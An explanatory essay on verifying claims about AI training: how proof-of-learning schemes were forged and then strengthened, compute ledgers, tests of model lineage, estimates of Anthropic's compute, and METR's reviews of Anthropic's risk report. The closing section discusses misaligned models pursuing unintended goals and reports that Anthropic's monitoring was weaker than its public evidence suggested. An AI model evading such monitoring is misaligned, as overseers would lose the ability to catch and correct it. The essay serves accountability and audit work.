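The idea dates from 2021, when Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning as a way for developers to show that they had trained a model rather than stolen it. Training runs were hard to repeat exactly, so their verifier accepted results within a tolerance. To save computation, it replayed only the largest updates in each pass through the data. The researchers assumed that a thief who attached a false history to someone else's weights would have to include a suspiciously large update somewhere.

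Both choices turned out to be weak points. In 2022, Rui Zhang, Jian Liu and colleagues started from finished weights and invented a series of checkpoints leading up to them. They then slightly changed the training examples until each replayed update landed within the tolerance. This took less computation than training the model. Congyu Fang, Hengrui Jia and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original scheme, published simpler attacks in 2023. One included enough large, genuine updates to fill the verifier's quota, so the verifier never checked the false one. Another used steps so small that any replay would fall within the tolerance.

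In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud shifted the focus from who owns a model to what data produced it. Their method, Proof-of-Training-Data, requires the developer to fix the random seed in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient starting point or data order. It also uses a model's tendency to do slightly better for a while on examples it has just seen. If a record places a batch between two checkpoints, the loss on that batch should fall more than the loss on similar unseen text. The verifier can test this without repeating the training. The method's checks caught all the attacks on Proof-of-Learning known at the time, but adding a few documents would barely affect such a test.

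Teodora Baluta, Ivica Nikolić and colleagues showed in 2023 that if the replayed weights must match exactly, different data provably could not have produced the same update at any of the checkpoints they sampled. Earlier researchers had called such updates forgeable because they accepted small errors in the match. The 2023 result gives developers a strong reason to use deterministic training, even if they never plan to repeat a whole run.

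Verde, which Arasu Arun and colleagues described in 2025, relies on exact repetition to settle disputes. Two or more parties run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee compares their checkpoints at the halfway point, then keeps halving the part where they disagree until it finds the first step that differs. For 937,500 steps, this takes about 20 rounds. The referee then finds the first operation in that step where the results differ and computes only that operation. The referee computes very little, but someone has to pay for a second training run, and at least one party must be honest.

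A developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out each training step correctly without revealing the examples or the weights. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, Kaizen, let a verifier check such a proof in 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes per step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 937,500 steps would take almost 27 years, and the invented model is 7,000 times as large.

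### Runs that the record leaves out

Even replaying every interval of Marin's released model would not reveal Bison, because Bison isn't part of the chain that led to the released weights. A replay also wouldn't reveal small experiments, discarded models or a teacher model that wrote some of the data. It can confirm that certain text produced certain weights, but not where the text came from.

To find omissions, the verifier needs a total to compare the record with. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log everything their chips do. Each entry would give the number of GPU-hours, the type of work and details such as the user, the type of chip, the model and the data. Their aim is to verify that a company has moved computing power away from making models more capable, but the same ledger could expose a missing branch:

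unexplained hours = chips × hours in the period − logged hours

A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its log covers 6.5 million, the company must explain the other 700,000 as idle time, repairs or work missing from the log.

Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version of the scheme would not withstand companies that tried to cheat, and that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. They base that figure on an argument about possible attacks, not on a trial at a company. A 6% error would also be too large for an auditor to detect many branches. Bison used about 14% of the combined tokens for Bison and the main run, so it would be noticeable in a ledger for that project alone. But in the accounts of a company with dozens of large projects, a branch of that size could easily fall within the error.

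### Testing weights for a common ancestor

If a developer states that it trained a model from random weights, an outsider may be able to test this without any record of the run. Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2025) designed a test for whether two models started from independent random weights. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, because renumbering them along with their connections doesn't change the model's behaviour. So if two models are unrelated, unit 17 in one should be no more similar to unit 17 in the other than to any other unit there.

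The tester measures how alike the two models are, renumbers one of them at random many times and measures again. If the original numbering gives a closer match than all of T random ones, the probability of such a result for unrelated models is

p = 1 / (T + 1)

so 99 renumberings can give a p-value as low as 0.01. The result doesn't depend on what data either model used. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 public models, the test correctly identified every related pair. A developer could defeat this version by renumbering the units on purpose, so the team also built one that first matches up units that behave alike. It showed which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when it cut that model down to start Llama 3.2 3B. This is about as close as AI comes to X-raying a panel.

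Outsiders often have no access to the weights. Two other tests from 2025 need only answers or probabilities from the suspect model.

| Test | What the tester needs | Sign of descent | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | Units match in their original order | All related pairs found among 210 |
| Ivica Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | The two models choose the same next token unusually often | 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived; it found 80–90% of derived models |
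| Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues | The ancestor's data order; the suspect's probabilities | The suspect does better on text the ancestor saw late in training | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 derived models |

Nikolić's team tested over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Up to one in ten of the accusations made with its method would be false, so a positive result can justify an inquiry but can't settle it. Kuditipudi's test gives much stronger evidence if the ancestor model's developer shuffled its training data at random and can prove the order of the data. One developer's training record can then serve as evidence about another developer's model. A hash of the order, published at the time, would show that nobody invented it later.

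A similarity measure is of little use until someone has tested it on unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B in how the spread of their attention weights varied from layer to layer. The group concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's model, which Huawei denied. Models with similar designs may show similar patterns even if neither was built on the other, so the correlation is much weaker evidence of copying than it looks.

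Even a sound test confirms only one link in a model's lineage. Zhu's test treats the two models alike, so it can't show which came first. It would also miss a student model trained from random weights on another model's answers, which is the kind of descent a developer could most easily leave out of the record.

### Estimating Anthropic's computation

Outsiders who can't run any of these checks have to estimate, and they rarely get to compare their estimates with a developer's own account. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave such an account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), stating that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then clarified that the figure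 included reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

In the same discussion, a commenter, Vladimir Nesov, revised an earlier guess about the Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov had based that guess partly on the price of using the models and a likely profit margin. The computation below uses the approximation C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of weights the model uses for each token.

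| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per weight | 120 | 60 |
| Training computation | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Equivalent in NVIDIA H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The computation fell by a factor of four but the number of chips only by half, because Nesov also dropped the assumption that Anthropic had trained in a faster 8-bit format. Several combinations of size, data, number format and chip efficiency would fit the same price. A developer's record of P and D would have settled the question.

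Kaplan's statement is also hard to enter in a record. An E13 Attribute Assignment attaches a claim to a particular thing, and "most Claude models" doesn't identify one. Nesov pointed out that the largest models could still have used more. The compiler could attach Kaplan's claim to the whole group of 2026 models, but not to Opus 4.6 or any other single release.

Some laws apply only above 10²⁶ operations, which might give a company a motive to understate such a figure, but that motive looks weak here. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports McCandlish's statement that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, which would bring more of its own models under regulation. McCandlish also accepted that disclosing the figure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. However, a low figure also makes the company's methods look efficient.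 The claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it for even one model.

### What METR's reviewers could see

Access to unpublished evidence can change an outsider's conclusion. Anthropic (2026) argued in its August *Risk Report* that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was unlikely. The public version had redactions, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument from the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presented the results in October.

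Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. But examples Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have overrated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

The terms of the review limit what readers can conclude. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they saw a fuller version of the company's account but not the logs behind it. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic's feedback, the reviewers made small wording changes, clarified some points and improved part of their methodology, but didn't change any conclusions. The review still included a critical finding, which is some evidence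 that the veto did little damage in this case, but not evidence about reviews that a company might block.

METR had wider access when it assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

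A provenance record can show the same dependence:

```
wasDerivedFrom(ex:publicReport, ex:internalReport)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:metrReview,   ex:internalReport)
wasAttributedTo(ex:internalReport, ex:anthropic)
wasAttributedTo(ex:metrReview,     ex:metr)
```

Readers could then see that the review relies on a document that Anthropic wrote and that they can't open. If the record also held a hash of the internal report, a court or regulator that later obtained a copy could check whether it was the version METR had read.

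Anthropic has since announced a plan, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company. They would have access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so they could choose for themselves which checkpoints to replay and which chip-hours to query. How much they could tell the public would still depend on who controls the redactions.
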